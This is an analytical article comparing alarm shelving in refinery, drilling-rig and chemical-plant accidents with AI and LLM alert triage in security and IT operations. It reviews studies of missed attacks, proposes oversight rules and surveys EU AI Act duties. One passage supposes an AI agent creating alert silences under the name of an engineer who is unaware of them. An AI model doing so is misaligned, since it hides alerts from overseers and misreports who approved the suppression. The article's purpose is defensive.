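- A table comparing Toledo with Texas City asks whether the high-level alarm led to an appropriate response. For the Toledo tower the answer is "No", and the explanation given is the shelving.

The passage on floods describes shelving as a legitimate tool, while the table describes this use of it as an inadequate response. Both can be true because operators can misuse a good tool. But the table does not identify the shelving as contributing to the deaths, so citing Toledo as a fire caused by shelved alarms goes beyond the investigators' findings.

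The investigators' choice of emphasis is defensible. They recommended overfill protection that doesn't rely solely on people, and if the tower had an automatic shut-off, it would matter much less whether someone had shelved its alarms. According to a later status summary by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the refinery's owner has since added such protection in the two units concerned, but the recommendation was meant to cover all the refinery's vessels.

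But leaving out the shelving and the gas alarm also meant that the refinery received no recommendation to check which of its safeguard alarms operators could shelve, or whether the software was keeping other alarms disabled. Other companies that read only the findings would have no reason to check either.

### Silenced so that people could sleep

According to one crew member, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon routinely silenced alarms. On 20 April 2010, while the rig was working on a well in the Gulf of Mexico, oil and gas burst up from below and exploded, killing eleven people. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) found that a number of gas detectors were bypassed or not working at the time.

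The report's account of the practice relies on Michael Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician. He testified that some detectors were routinely set to "inhibited" mode, so gas would register on a control panel but no alarm would sound. In the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010), Williams says he discovered this about a year earlier and complained repeatedly, most recently three days before the explosion. He was told that managers didn't want false alarms waking people at 3 a.m.

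This wasn't shelving as ISA-18.2 defines it, because the alarms would not have come back automatically. Someone had to decide to restore them, and on this account the people with the authority to do so were the ones who wanted quiet.

The rig's owner, Transocean, rejected the criticism. In a statement reported by Fox News, it said the rig's hundreds of fire and gas alarms had all been tested and not bypassed, and that a person on the bridge sounded the general alarm when conditions required it. It added that too many false alarms can themselves be a safety risk. The company also released part of an inspection report from that April. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes the report as finding no detectors inhibited "other than units being serviced".

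Part of the disagreement is over what "inhibited" meant. The U.S. Coast Guard agrees with Transocean that somebody had to sound the general alarm by hand. If so, inhibiting a detector removed only the sound in the control rooms. But an alarm there wouldn't normally wake people in their cabins, so the explanation Williams was given makes more sense if some alarms could sound in the sleeping quarters automatically. The published accounts don't resolve this.

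Several gas alarms reached the bridge on the night of the explosion, so missing alarms weren't the main problem. The officer on watch could reach the controls for the general alarm and the emergency engine shutdown, but used neither in response to the gas alarms. Neither her training nor any procedure called for her to shut down the engines. The U.S. Coast Guard thinks an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms, though the engines also kept the rig in position above the well.

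It's also doubtful that louder alarms would have saved the eleven people who died. Seven were last seen on or near the drill floor, where the crew was already dealing with the blowout. The other four were in a pump room, and one witness testified that its gas alarm did sound before the explosions. So although there is fairly good evidence that alarms were routinely silenced, there is only weak evidence that this caused any deaths.

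The same investigation describes a bypass that had become permanent. A control panel on the drill floor was kept at a slightly higher air pressure than its surroundings to keep flammable gas out. If the pressure fell, the panel's power was supposed to shut down automatically. The crew thought this happened too often, so they bypassed the shutdown. The chief electrician had heard from a colleague that it had "been in bypass for five years" and that the whole fleet did the same. The crew had bypassed a shutdown rather than an alarm, but the case shows how long a temporary measure can last.

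### An alarm that operators no longer believed

Three months earlier, an accident at DuPont's chemical plant in Belle, West Virginia, had shown that Transocean had a point about false alarms. Production of methyl chloride, a toxic and extremely flammable gas, had just started when a rupture disc burst. A rupture disc is a thin plate that breaks at a set pressure to protect equipment. Gas began to escape into a part of a building where people seldom went.

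The burst disc triggered an alarm, which nobody had shelved or disabled. But the alarm had a history of going off for no reason, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2011) found that operators had come to regard it as a nuisance they could safely ignore. The leak lasted five days, until a separate monitor detected gas in the air on 22 January 2010. About 2,000 pounds had escaped by then.

Operators had learned not to trust the first alarm, which indicated a broken disc, but they went to look when the air monitor detected gas in the building. The monitor worked because it measured something different. Operators would probably have distrusted a second alarm on the disc too.

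No acute health effects were reported from the DuPont accident, so it was milder than Toledo or Deepwater Horizon. But it is unusually clear evidence about alarms, because the alarm was correct, no flood was reported to have hidden it, and the investigators said plainly why people ignored it. They recommended that DuPont set up a company-wide alarm management programme with measures to prevent nuisance alarms. A status summary by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board adds that alarms and automatic safeguards had not been in proper working order before the unit started up, and that this was the first of three accidents at the plant within 33 hours.

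The operators at Belle ignored the faulty alarm. Shelving it would have given them the same quiet, and if they had written down why they shelved it, the plant would also have had a record of the fault and a reason to repair it.

### What inspectors can see

Inspectors sometimes find silenced alarms before an accident. In September 2009, seven months before the explosion on Deepwater Horizon, auditors working for BP found two gas detectors and seven fire detectors out of order. They also found that several faults and an override, shown on the fire and gas panel in the drill shack (the cabin from which the driller works), had together disabled the detection system. The driller and assistant driller on duty didn't know it was disabled.

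Of the episodes described here, this one is the closest to a forgotten suppressed alarm. The override was visible on the panel, and the people who depended on the system were sitting in the same cabin. A list of shelved alarms can fail in the same way if nobody is assigned to read it.

The inspection in April 2010 gave a much better impression of the system, if the passage Transocean released is representative. The company may have repaired the system in between. Or the crew may have inhibited detectors mainly at night, when people were asleep, so that inspectors who came during the day found them working. An inspection shows only which alarms are suppressed at that moment, so it can easily miss intermittent suppression. To detect that, inspectors need the log of every suppression since their last visit.

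A good result for the detectors is also little evidence of the condition of the rest of a rig. The U.S. Coast Guard reports that an audit of Deepwater Horizon from the same month found electrical equipment in "bad condition" in areas where flammable gas could be present. Transocean may well have quoted from this audit.

The disabled gas alarm at Toledo would have been harder to find by inspection, because the log would have contained no record of an operator silencing it and its setting matched the approved one. Inspectors would have had to identify which alarms were supposed to warn the control room about a gas leak, then test each one all the way to the console.

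### The missing case

The rules on shelving are mainly meant to prevent accidents in which a forgotten shelved alarm hides a danger, and none of these accidents is of that kind. At Toledo, only three minutes passed between the shelving and the overflow, which is hardly long enough to forget the alarm. On Deepwater Horizon, inhibiting the detectors was a deliberate policy, according to the technician. At Belle, the alarm sounded and people ignored it.

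The best-known investigations are a poor place to look for forgotten alarms, partly because of which events get investigated, so they don't show that such alarms are harmless. The CSB deals with releases that kill or seriously injure someone or cause substantial damage. At the time of the Deepwater Horizon explosion, rigs registered abroad had to report accidents to the Coast Guard only if they caused deaths or serious or numerous injuries. An operator who discovers that a tank alarm has been shelved for hours, restores it and finds the tank half full has nothing to report under either rule.

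Companies' own investigations can miss such details too. In November 2019, before the Toledo fire, operators at the refinery opened the same valve to relieve the same overhead drum, and naphtha overflowed into the fuel gas drum. That time they closed the valve before any reached the furnaces. The refinery's investigators asked "why" five times, a common method that tends to lead to a single cause. They identified frozen pipework as the cause, and both of their recommendations were about that.

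A hazard review of the gas plant three months later didn't cover the incident, because the fuel gas drum was part of another unit's review. If somebody had shelved an alarm in 2019, investigators looking into frozen pipework would have had little reason to mention it. The incident became public only because the CSB investigated the fire.

Varied vocabulary also makes these cases harder to find. The accounts of Toledo and Deepwater Horizon use "shelved", "disabled", "inhibited", "bypassed" and "override" for ways of preventing an alarm or a shutdown from working. A search of accident reports for "shelved" would find Toledo's two tower alarms but miss its gas alarm and every example from Deepwater Horizon. When investigators write only that operators "failed to respond" to a high level, a reader can't tell whether the alarm was on the screen.

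The people involved may also be reluctant to write up the incident, because forgetting a shelved alarm is embarrassing. Once the alarm is restored, the only trace of the mistake may be in the control system's log.

That log is probably the best place to look. It can also cover the time when an alarm is shelved, so a company could list every time in the past year that a measurement passed the setpoint of a shelved alarm, how far it went and how long it stayed there. Most of these cases would come from the chattering sensors that shelving is meant for, but a few might be near misses that nobody noticed. The search depends on complete records, however. At Toledo the radar gauge on the fuel gas drum stopped sending its readings to the refinery's archive in August 2021, and the fault was still there when the drum overflowed 13 months later.

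## How is AI used to sort alerts today, and what can it hide?

A control system's log can at least show what a shelved alarm would have reported. Software that sorts alerts with machine learning or a language model doesn't always leave that much behind. This kind of alert triage has gone furthest in computer security and IT, where some systems close alerts without a person, and it is starting to reach plant control rooms. (In security and IT, an "alert" is any warning that lands in somebody's queue, however urgent.)

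### One alert, step by step

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case from a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computers for break-ins. A detection rule raises an alert with a severity of 3 out of 15, reporting that a user has logged in to the mail server.

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, then searches the logs for context and finds seven successful logins to the same account from one internal address within three minutes. Its initial explanation is an attack, because the logins come too fast for a person. A second instance of the model generates counterarguments: no logins failed or came from outside, and a mail program that keeps reconnecting would look the same. A third instance compares the two positions and correctly closes the alert as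 harmless.

Simpler systems use a score instead of the discussion. The possible outcomes are much the same in all systems: the software can close the alert, merge it with others under one heading, move it down the list, or escalate it to a person.

### What a good score still loses

Suppose a centre receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real. Its triage catches 95% of the real alerts and dismisses 90% of the false ones.

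- Real alerts passed to people: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 a day
- False alerts passed to people: 9,990 × 0.10 = 999 a day
- Real alerts lost: 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 a day

After triage, people still have about 1,000 alerts a day to read, and only one in 106 is real. The triage also misses a real alert every two days, or about 180 a year. To miss only one a year, it would have to catch 99.97% of real alerts.

Real alerts can be even rarer than this. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 87 core studies, cites measurements from one large SOC where about one alert in 10,000 was linked to a true attack.

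With numbers like these, a product can have very high accuracy and still miss most attacks. A program that closed all 10,000 alerts, including the ten real ones, would be right 99.9% of the time. The headline figure in Rapid7's *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Benign Alert Accuracy* (2025) is therefore not enough to judge the product by. If it means that 99.93% of the alerts the product closes are harmless, the product could be closing seven of the ten real alerts in this example. It may do far better, but to know, a buyer would need the miss rate, which is the share of real alerts that never reach a person.

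### In the control room

Most machine learning for plant alarms is designed to recognize a flood while it is still unfolding. The software compares the alarms so far with earlier floods and selects the fault that fits best. Tamascelli did this with word2vec, a technique that learns which words tend to appear near one another, by treating alarms as words. Other methods trace alarms back through the plant's connections to rank the likely causes. A classifier can identify only the faults in its training data, so some designs also check whether a flood resembles any known one. The flood at Toledo, where several faults made one another worse, would have been difficult for any of these methods to handle.

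Tamascelli tested the method on simulated alarms from the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard chemical plant model used in many of these studies. Simulator results may overstate how well a method works in a real plant. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on data from a real facility that circulates hot sodium. The detectors had to find deliberate disturbances while raising false alarms no more than 0.1% of the time, which is one or two a day for a detector that makes one judgement a minute. On the simulator, the older statistical methods caught every instance of six of the seven disturbances at the second of four severity levels. On the real data, detection rates fell unevenly, and neural networks did worst. The two plants share no equipment, so part of the drop may come from the change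 of plant.

High accuracy can also hide missed alerts in industry. In *AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps* (2025), a support vector machine model was 97% to 99% accurate on real pump data, but its recall, the share of real alerts it found, ranged from 0.67 down to zero. Another model in the study scored 100% on every measure. However, for at least part of the work, the researchers labelled the data using fixed limits and percentiles, and a model can get a perfect score by relearning those limits.

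Language-model assistants are newer. Emerson's product sheet *Ovation Alarm Insight Agent* (2026) describes one that condenses an alarm flood into a ranked summary with root causes highlighted, and also picks out nuisance alarms for engineers to review. An operator has to rely on the summary while the plant is in trouble, with less time to check it than engineers have to review the nuisance alarms. According to *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026), large language models in process engineering have so far mostly been used outside the control loop, for tasks such as explaining faults and offline planning.

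*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested LLMs that act on alarms, using a simulated acetone plant with 22 alarms and 20 fault scenarios. Without intervention, the plant stopped in 18 scenarios. When each proposed action was checked, three of the four LLMs tested reduced that number to between 5 and 8. With the smallest model, the plant stopped in 15 scenarios when another LLM checked the actions, compared with 13 when there was no check and 7 when fixed rules were used.

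These results show that an LLM can often choose a useful response, but they compare it only with a plant that has no operator. A trained operator might also have prevented many of the 18 stops. The number of plant stops is also not a miss rate for alarms. In four scenarios, all involving lost condenser cooling, none of the single actions tested could have prevented a stop, however well the model read the alarms.

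### In security centres

Some SOCs keep a person in charge of every decision. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, spent 14 months in a university's SOC and built an assistant that gathers evidence and drafts a report. It can read the centre's systems but not change them, and an analyst closes each alert. Analysts reused its output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time. The researchers examined whether analysts would use the drafts, adapt the assistant and work faster, not how many attacks they missed. Analysts who rely on such convenient drafts may never see evidence the assistant leaves out.

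Other systems close alerts themselves. *CORTEX* (2025) describes one called AACT, which learns from analysts' past actions to close harmless alerts and escalate critical ones. This saves effort, but the model can also learn the analysts' bad habits. A model trained on the actions of the crews at Texas City would have learned to ignore the 72% level alarm.

Tsegai and colleagues measured how often such closures are wrong. They replayed four days of recorded network activity that included an attack in several stages, and took a sample of 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to the attack. They had an LLM investigate every alert by searching the logs, under each of five common ways of directing it. The best method missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%. There were 26 attack alerts that all five methods missed.

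Many of the errors followed searches that found nothing. One method lets the model search repeatedly, choosing each step based on the last result. When all of its searches came back empty, the model using this method dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. An empty result may only mean that the model looked in the wrong place. The board operator at Texas City similarly took a silent alarm as confirmation that the level had dropped.

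Having the model review its own decisions made them worse. In one method, the review corrected 25 mistakes but turned 132 correct decisions into wrong ones. The researchers then built the three-part system from the mail-server example, which demands stronger evidence for closing an alert than for escalating it. It missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people, of which only about 12 were false. At the same rates, the centre with 10,000 alerts a day would have about 130 to read and would miss a real one every three days.

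The improvement is large, but the test may have been easy in one respect. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than the new system. Nobody would have known this in advance, though, and the same errors are routine on many real websites. The new system also missed four of the five alerts from the two rarest stages, one of which was the attacker gaining administrator rights. A SOC would probably care more about that stage than about another hundred web errors, but five alerts are too few to support a conclusion, as the researchers say.

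All these figures come from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, so newer models may do better. Results also vary widely between models. In the same three-part system, on a smaller sample with 54 attack alerts, Gemma4 31B missed no attack alerts but escalated about 31 harmless ones, while Llama 3.1 8B missed 49 of the 54.

### In IT operations

Companies that run large websites use triage mainly to merge and rank alerts. One failed server can set off alerts in everything that depends on it, much as the furnace pump can in a refinery. OpenNMS, which makes network-monitoring software, has long grouped alarms that are close together in time and in the network. It acknowledges that such alarms don't always share a cause, and now offers an LLM as another way to group them.

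*AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used by an internet company with hundreds of millions of customers. Its filter starts with an invented alert that goes off every minute. A small model looks at how often alerts occur together and which labels they share to learn which real alerts behave like the invented one, and treats those as noise. An LLM then reads the remaining alerts from each minute. If it finds nothing to act on, the system stays silent. Otherwise, the LLM writes a summary with a likely cause, a solution and a list of up to five alerts.

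On one gaming platform, the filter cut 300,000 alerts a day to about 15,000, and the average repair time fell from 156 minutes to 21. The filter's F1 score for critical alerts was 0.92. F1 combines recall, the share of critical alerts that are retained, with precision, the share of retained alerts that are critical, so the filter could have missed anywhere from none to about 15% of critical alerts. An alert that is active most of the time is usually noise, like many standing alarms in a plant, but a fault that was already present when training began can look the same to the filter.

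*Agentic Observability* (Bharadwaj and Tu, 2026) describes a more modest use at Adobe, where LLM agents investigate each alert and post a diagnosis for the engineers. Over 12 weeks and 250 alerts, the agents named the faulty component correctly 88.4% of the time, compared with 82.4% for engineers handling similar alerts earlier, and took 2.3 minutes on average instead of 18.4. About 29 diagnoses were wrong, and each could send an engineer to the wrong place, though the alert itself stays visible. The study didn't measure missed alerts.

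### Hidden with a record, and without one

When software closes an alert, it normally records the time and a reason, and people can later list and check the closed alerts. This is open suppression, comparable to shelving. The other outcomes can keep people from seeing an alert just as effectively, even though nobody has suppressed it.

| What happens to the alert | What a person sees | What the record shows |
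|---|---|---|
| The software closes it | Nothing, outside the list of closed alerts | When and why it was closed |
| The software ranks it low | A line far down the queue | An open alert that nobody has reached |
| The software merges it | One heading for the whole group | A member of a group |
| A summary leaves it out | Nothing in the summary | Usually just the original alert |

An AI model that ranks alerts can hide most real attacks without closing any alerts. *CT0* (2026) tested a cybersecurity model on 1.59 million alerts, which the researchers combined into 47,064 groups. The researchers assumed that analysts had time for the top quarter each hour. Of the 1,621 groups that belonged to attacks, the model placed only 6.0% in that quarter, compared with 42.4% when sorting by the number of alerts alone and about 26% when choosing at random. The model was given only the type of alert and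 a rough count, so the test doesn't show that ranking always fails. But about 1,500 attack groups would have stayed open in the queue, so a report on wrongly closed alerts would not have included them.

Fixed severity levels have the same effect on a smaller scale. The Hacker News (2026) published a vendor's data on 25 million alerts. Nearly 1% of the confirmed incidents began as alerts labelled low-severity or informational, which many teams never look at.

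Merging alerts can make the record misleading. Suppose software groups 40 alerts under "database slow", but one has a different cause. An engineer fixes the database and closes the group. The log may now show that a person closed all 40, although nobody looked at the one with a different cause.

A summary is even harder to check afterwards, because it looks complete. The kind Yu and colleagues describe lists at most five alerts. In the 75 minutes before the Toledo fire, alarms came from 203 different points, so an operator shown only five alerts would have depended heavily on which five the system chose. When the LLM classifies a situation as needing no action, the engineers get no summary. Yu and colleagues report 98% accuracy for this classification. If the system runs this check every minute, a 2% error rate means about 29 errors a day, including both needless messages and missed warnings.

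Results from the same company hint at how engineers might judge the filter's decisions if they reviewed them first. The system also proposed changes to 1,174 alert rules, and engineers accepted 375. They were most reluctant to accept conditions based on time, such as silencing a daily spike, and approved 30 of 285. Some of the rejected changes may have been harmless but not worth the effort. Still, engineers rejected about two-thirds of the proposals, while the live filter removes some 285,000 alerts a day from one platform without their approval.

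A record helps only if someone reviews it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of security detection rules. When a rule produces too many false alarms, its maintainers write an exception into it, and the version history preserves each exception. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years. People wrote these exceptions, usually for good reasons, and anyone can read them, but they still accumulated, like alarms that a crew shelves again every shift.

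### Why there is no Toledo for AI triage

There seems to be no well-documented public case in which AI triage closed or buried a real alert and serious harm followed. *CORTEX* cites the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target, but in that case people failed to act on warnings they had received, so it was closer to an ordinary alarm flood.

This is weak evidence that such cases don't happen. Tsegai and colleagues could count the missed attacks because they knew in advance which alerts were real. A working SOC doesn't know this, and an attack that its software has closed looks like any other closed alert until damage appears elsewhere. Spot checks find few of these missed attacks. In the example with 10,000 alerts a day, the triage closes about 9,000, and only one in 18,000 of those is real. An analyst who rechecked 100 closed alerts every day without error would find a real one about every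 six months, and in that time the triage would have missed about 90.

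## Which alarm rules carry over to AI alert triage?

Most control-room rules for hiding alarms could also govern software that sorts alerts, provided people apply them to groups of alerts instead of single ones. No published proposal appears to apply all of these rules to AI triage, so how each would work there is mostly inference.

*ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging the advice that language models give to industrial plants, comes closest to covering AI alert triage. It cites ISA-18.2 and lists management of change, operator training and accountable approval among the conditions for any deployment. But it covers only advice to operators and doesn't address hiding alerts from them.

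Alarm rules have moved between fields before. IOGP's *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), from an association of oil and gas producers, draws on the experience of nuclear power. Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, uses deadbands, delays and shelving from ISA-18.2 on a particle detector's cooling system, according to *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025). In Operations Engineering Journal's *Alarm Fatigue Is Not a Human Problem*, an engineer reports cutting a data centre's alarms by more than 90% after an ISA-18.2 review. All these alarms concern equipment, whereas security alerts mostly concern what people and programs do, and some of those people are trying to avoid detection.

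### A response and an owner

A security team could write down the cause, consequence, corrective action and time to respond for each type of alert, the same four things exida lists for a plant alarm. Many IT teams already keep similar instructions, called runbooks.

The response to almost every security alert is "investigate", which is little better than acknowledging it. The instruction becomes useful when it names the evidence that would settle the question. For the mail-server logins in the earlier example, that evidence would include any failed logins and any logins from outside. If nobody has written instructions for a type of alert, the triage system should pass it to a person.

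Some alerts need no response because an automatic safeguard has already acted. Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization* explains that when a safety trip leaves the operator nothing to prevent, the plant can log a message instead of raising an alarm. By the same reasoning, a login the server refused could go straight to a log. A hundred refusals in a row may still be the start of a break-in, so the team would need a separate alert for repeated refusals.

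Requiring a named owner for each suppression is easy, but the name may be unreliable. Prometheus Alertmanager, a widely used open-source program that sends monitoring alerts to engineers, lets them create a "silence" for alerts with certain labels. AWS's *PutAlertManagerSilences* lists a silence's fields as the labels to match, a start, an end, a creator and a comment. The creator field is only text, and in the version AWS describes for its customers, the person setting up a silence can change the name and leave the comment blank.

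AI agents can already create silences too. Glama's *create-silence* describes a community-written tool that requires an end time, a username and a reason. The agent supplies all three, so it could name an engineer who doesn't know about the silence. A triage system should instead take the owner's name from that person's login when they approve the request.

The owner also needs the authority to end the suppression. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns companies that an organizational chart doesn't prove human oversight. It wants them to name a reviewer and specify what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and whom to call next.

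### Time limits and early restoration

Like a shelved alarm, every Alertmanager silence has an end time. Grafana's *Configure silences*, the manual for a monitoring product, adds that a silence stops notifications while the system keeps evaluating the alerts. Engineers can therefore check later what they would have seen. But the format allows an end time ten years ahead, so a company would have to set its own maximum.

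Security products vary in whether suppression expires. In Microsoft Sentinel, an administrator can set an expiry date on a rule that closes incidents or leave the rule in force indefinitely. An exception written into a detection rule has no expiry date, which may help explain why so many of the exceptions in the SigmaHQ collection were still there after three years.

A learned filter is harder to put on a timer, because a model that has learned to treat a type of alert as noise has no separate rule that can expire. Engineers would have to build one around the model, so that after a set date all alerts of that type go to people again until somebody renews the suppression. They should also stagger the dates, or many suppressions will expire at once and cause a flood.

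As with shelving, a time limit on suppressing alerts gives little protection by itself. If analysts must act within 30 minutes of a break-in, a 24-hour suppression will expire soon enough for only about one in 48 of the break-ins that happen while it is active.

Restoring alerts when conditions change is therefore more useful than restoring them on a schedule. Alertmanager does a simple version of this with inhibition rules, which hide one alert only while another is active. An AI triage system could restore a class of alerts when their number jumps, when a new machine or account appears among them, or when another detection rule raises an alert about the same account. Ordinary code should check these conditions, because a model that has misjudged the alerts may misjudge the changes too. The system should also restore alerts when data is missing, as a well-designed plant does when it loses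 a signal.

### What is hidden, and what nobody may hide

A list of hidden alarms works in a plant because it is short. A triage system that closes 9,000 alerts a day needs a list of alert classes instead. Each line should show what the system is closing, how many it has closed so far, who approved the closures and when they end. KodeKloud, a training company, teaches engineers to distinguish pending, active and expired silences, and warns that a silence matching a broad label such as "production" can hide critical problems. An AI system's requests to silence alerts also need to be checked for broad conditions, since one careless condition could cover alerts from half the company.

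The list should also include alerts the software ranked so low that nobody opened them, as happened to most of the attacks in *CT0*. A line reading "2,300 alerts unopened after four hours" would at least show the size of the problem. Access to the list needs limits, however, because an intruder who saw it would learn which activity nobody is watching.

Some alerts should never go through the filter. Fermilab applies a similar rule to its detector, where critical alarms notify the person on duty at any hour and others wait for the next working day. In a security centre, the alerts that skip the filter might include those for new administrator accounts, deleted logs and disabled backups. Simple code should send these to a person before they reach the model, so that the model's output cannot hide them.

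The class of alerts sent to people has to stay small. If it contained 5% of 10,000 daily alerts, people would get 500 a day, or about one every three minutes. But a small class leaves out attacks that begin with a minor alert. Someone also has to test that the alerts in the class reach the analyst's screen, because approved settings can be wrong, as they were for Toledo's gas alarm.

### Changes, floods and audits

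In a plant, management of change can apply to a change in a single setpoint. For AI triage, it would have to cover the model, its instructions, its training data, the data it can search and the score at which it closes an alert. Changing any of these can affect alerts that nobody meant to change.

A practical review would run yesterday's alerts through the old and new versions of the triage model and compare the results. If they disagree on 0.5% of 10,000 alerts, an analyst can read all 50, starting with those that only the new version closes. This won't show how the new version treats attacks that weren't in yesterday's data, so the team should add recorded attacks. The review also works only if the supplier announces changes, so a company that rents a model over the internet should insist on a fixed version.

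A target for single floods also makes sense in a security centre, where an attacker can cause the flood. *RADAMS* (2021) describes informational denial-of-service attacks, which overload the people who inspect alerts, and proposes choosing alerts according to how much a person can attend to. But a filter can meet any target for the number of alerts by closing more of them. The centre should count alerts before and after the filter, and also set a limit on missed alerts.

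*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) proposes setting the AI's threshold by the number of analysts an organisation has. This is realistic about staffing, but if the threshold rises during a flood, the system will close more alerts about real attacks just when an attacker wants it to. So far the model has run only in simulation. It counts every flagged alert that nobody reviews as dealt with, so detection appears to fall when analysts review more alerts.

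Of the plant practices, auditing needs the most adaptation. Plant auditors can test a few hundred important alarms, but rereading a sample of closed alerts is unlikely to find rare mistakes. If a share *p* of the closed alerts is real, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. An auditor who checks 300 closed alerts and finds no real ones can therefore be about 95% confident only that less than 1% are real. In the earlier example, one closed alert in 18,000 was real, so the auditor would need to check about 54,000 alerts, or six days' closures, for a 95% chance of finding even one.

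Planting test attacks is much more efficient because it measures the miss rate directly. If a team plants 300 and all of them reach an analyst, the system probably misses fewer than 1% of attacks of that kind. The team should generate real suspicious activity and follow the resulting alert to the analyst's screen. Inserting a ready-made alert partway through would leave the earlier steps untested, like pushing up the float at Texas City with a rod. The result applies only to the kinds of attack the team thought to plant.

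An audit should also cover the people involved. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors are insufficient, because many failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody carried out. A log might show that an analyst approved a suppression at 9:25, but not whether the analyst opened any of the alerts first. Recording which alerts the analyst opened would help to show whether they reviewed them before approving the suppression.

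### Protection when nobody reads the alert

Automatic protection may carry over best, because it doesn't depend on correct triage. In the simulated plant that Vyas and Mercangöz used to test language models, a worsening fault triggers an alarm, then an interlock (an automatic protective action), and finally a plant shutdown. Acknowledging the alarm doesn't clear the interlock, so a model that wrongly considers the alarm resolved can't remove the protection by acknowledging it.

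Companies have comparable protection against intruders, and it doesn't depend on an analyst noticing anything. They can store backups that no ordinary account can delete, separate important servers from the rest of the network, and require a second proof of identity for risky actions.

Automatic shutdowns are harder to carry over. A tank overflows at a known level, but no fixed amount of downloaded data separates theft from legitimate work. A strict limit would lock out staff, and an attacker could trigger the lock deliberately to stop work. The shutdown also has to be independent of the triage. If both rely on the same logs, an intruder who stops the logging disables both.

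### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes a few similar safeguards compulsory, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can identify risks and substantial changes and monitor how the systems operate. It sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems and doesn't specifically require a record of each hidden alert or the reason for hiding it.

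The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Six months may be too short for triage. The analyst in the earlier example, who rechecked 100 closed alerts a day, would find about one mistake in that time, and by then the logs that might explain similar mistakes could be gone.

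The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing an AI system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override it or stop it in a safe state. A triage system's safe state needs planning, because switching off the filter could put 10,000 alerts a day in front of people who can read 1,000. The organisation should have fixed rules ready to replace the filter.

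These articles contain no time limit on suppression, no protected class of alerts and no target for floods. They also don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure and emergency calls, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Whether retraining a filter counts as such a change is likely to be disputed.

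These duties would probably not apply to most triage systems in security and IT. The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which was open for comment until 23 July 2026, includes examples. Those below are from the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* and *Essential Services*.

| What the AI system does | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Ranks waiting emergency calls, while a person makes the decision | Yes |
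| Sets the order of patients in an emergency department | Yes |
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes |
| Finds anomalies in power-grid data to support decisions on critical functions such as shutdowns | Yes |
| Finds anomalies in power-grid data for an operator to check | No |
| Warns a grid control centre of a coming outage | No |
| Watches a grid's computer network for intruders | No |
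| Manages trouble tickets for digital infrastructure | No |

The two examples about anomalies in grid data are hard to tell apart, since an operator who checks an anomaly may well be deciding about a shutdown. The European Commission notes, when explaining why outage warnings aren't high-risk, that a false warning causes no outage. It doesn't discuss missed warnings, but it does say that the system is only one precaution among several. This reasoning applies better to a tool that adds warnings than to a filter that removes them.

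A filter for plant alarms might qualify. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, lists "controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function" among the draft criteria. Software that decides whether a safety alarm reaches the operator arguably does this. But the infrastructure category covers road traffic, digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and doesn't name refineries or chemical plants. A filter at those sites might have to qualify as part of a regulated product.

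Much also depends on how the supplier describes the filter. Under the amended definition, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and the European Union lets the provider define that purpose. Tools meant only for "user assistance" don't count. But the definition also covers any component whose failure would endanger people or property, however the supplier describes it.

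Companies that want to comply early have little technical guidance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duties.

### Where the comparison fails

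The team at Solvay's Pasadena plant could review its 9,000 alarms because it had a list of them, and a pump fails in a limited number of ways. Nobody can list every possible security alert, because a new program, employee or method of attack can produce a combination that nobody has considered. A team can review the detection rules that raise the alerts, since those are finite, but it can't decide in advance what every alert from a rule will mean.

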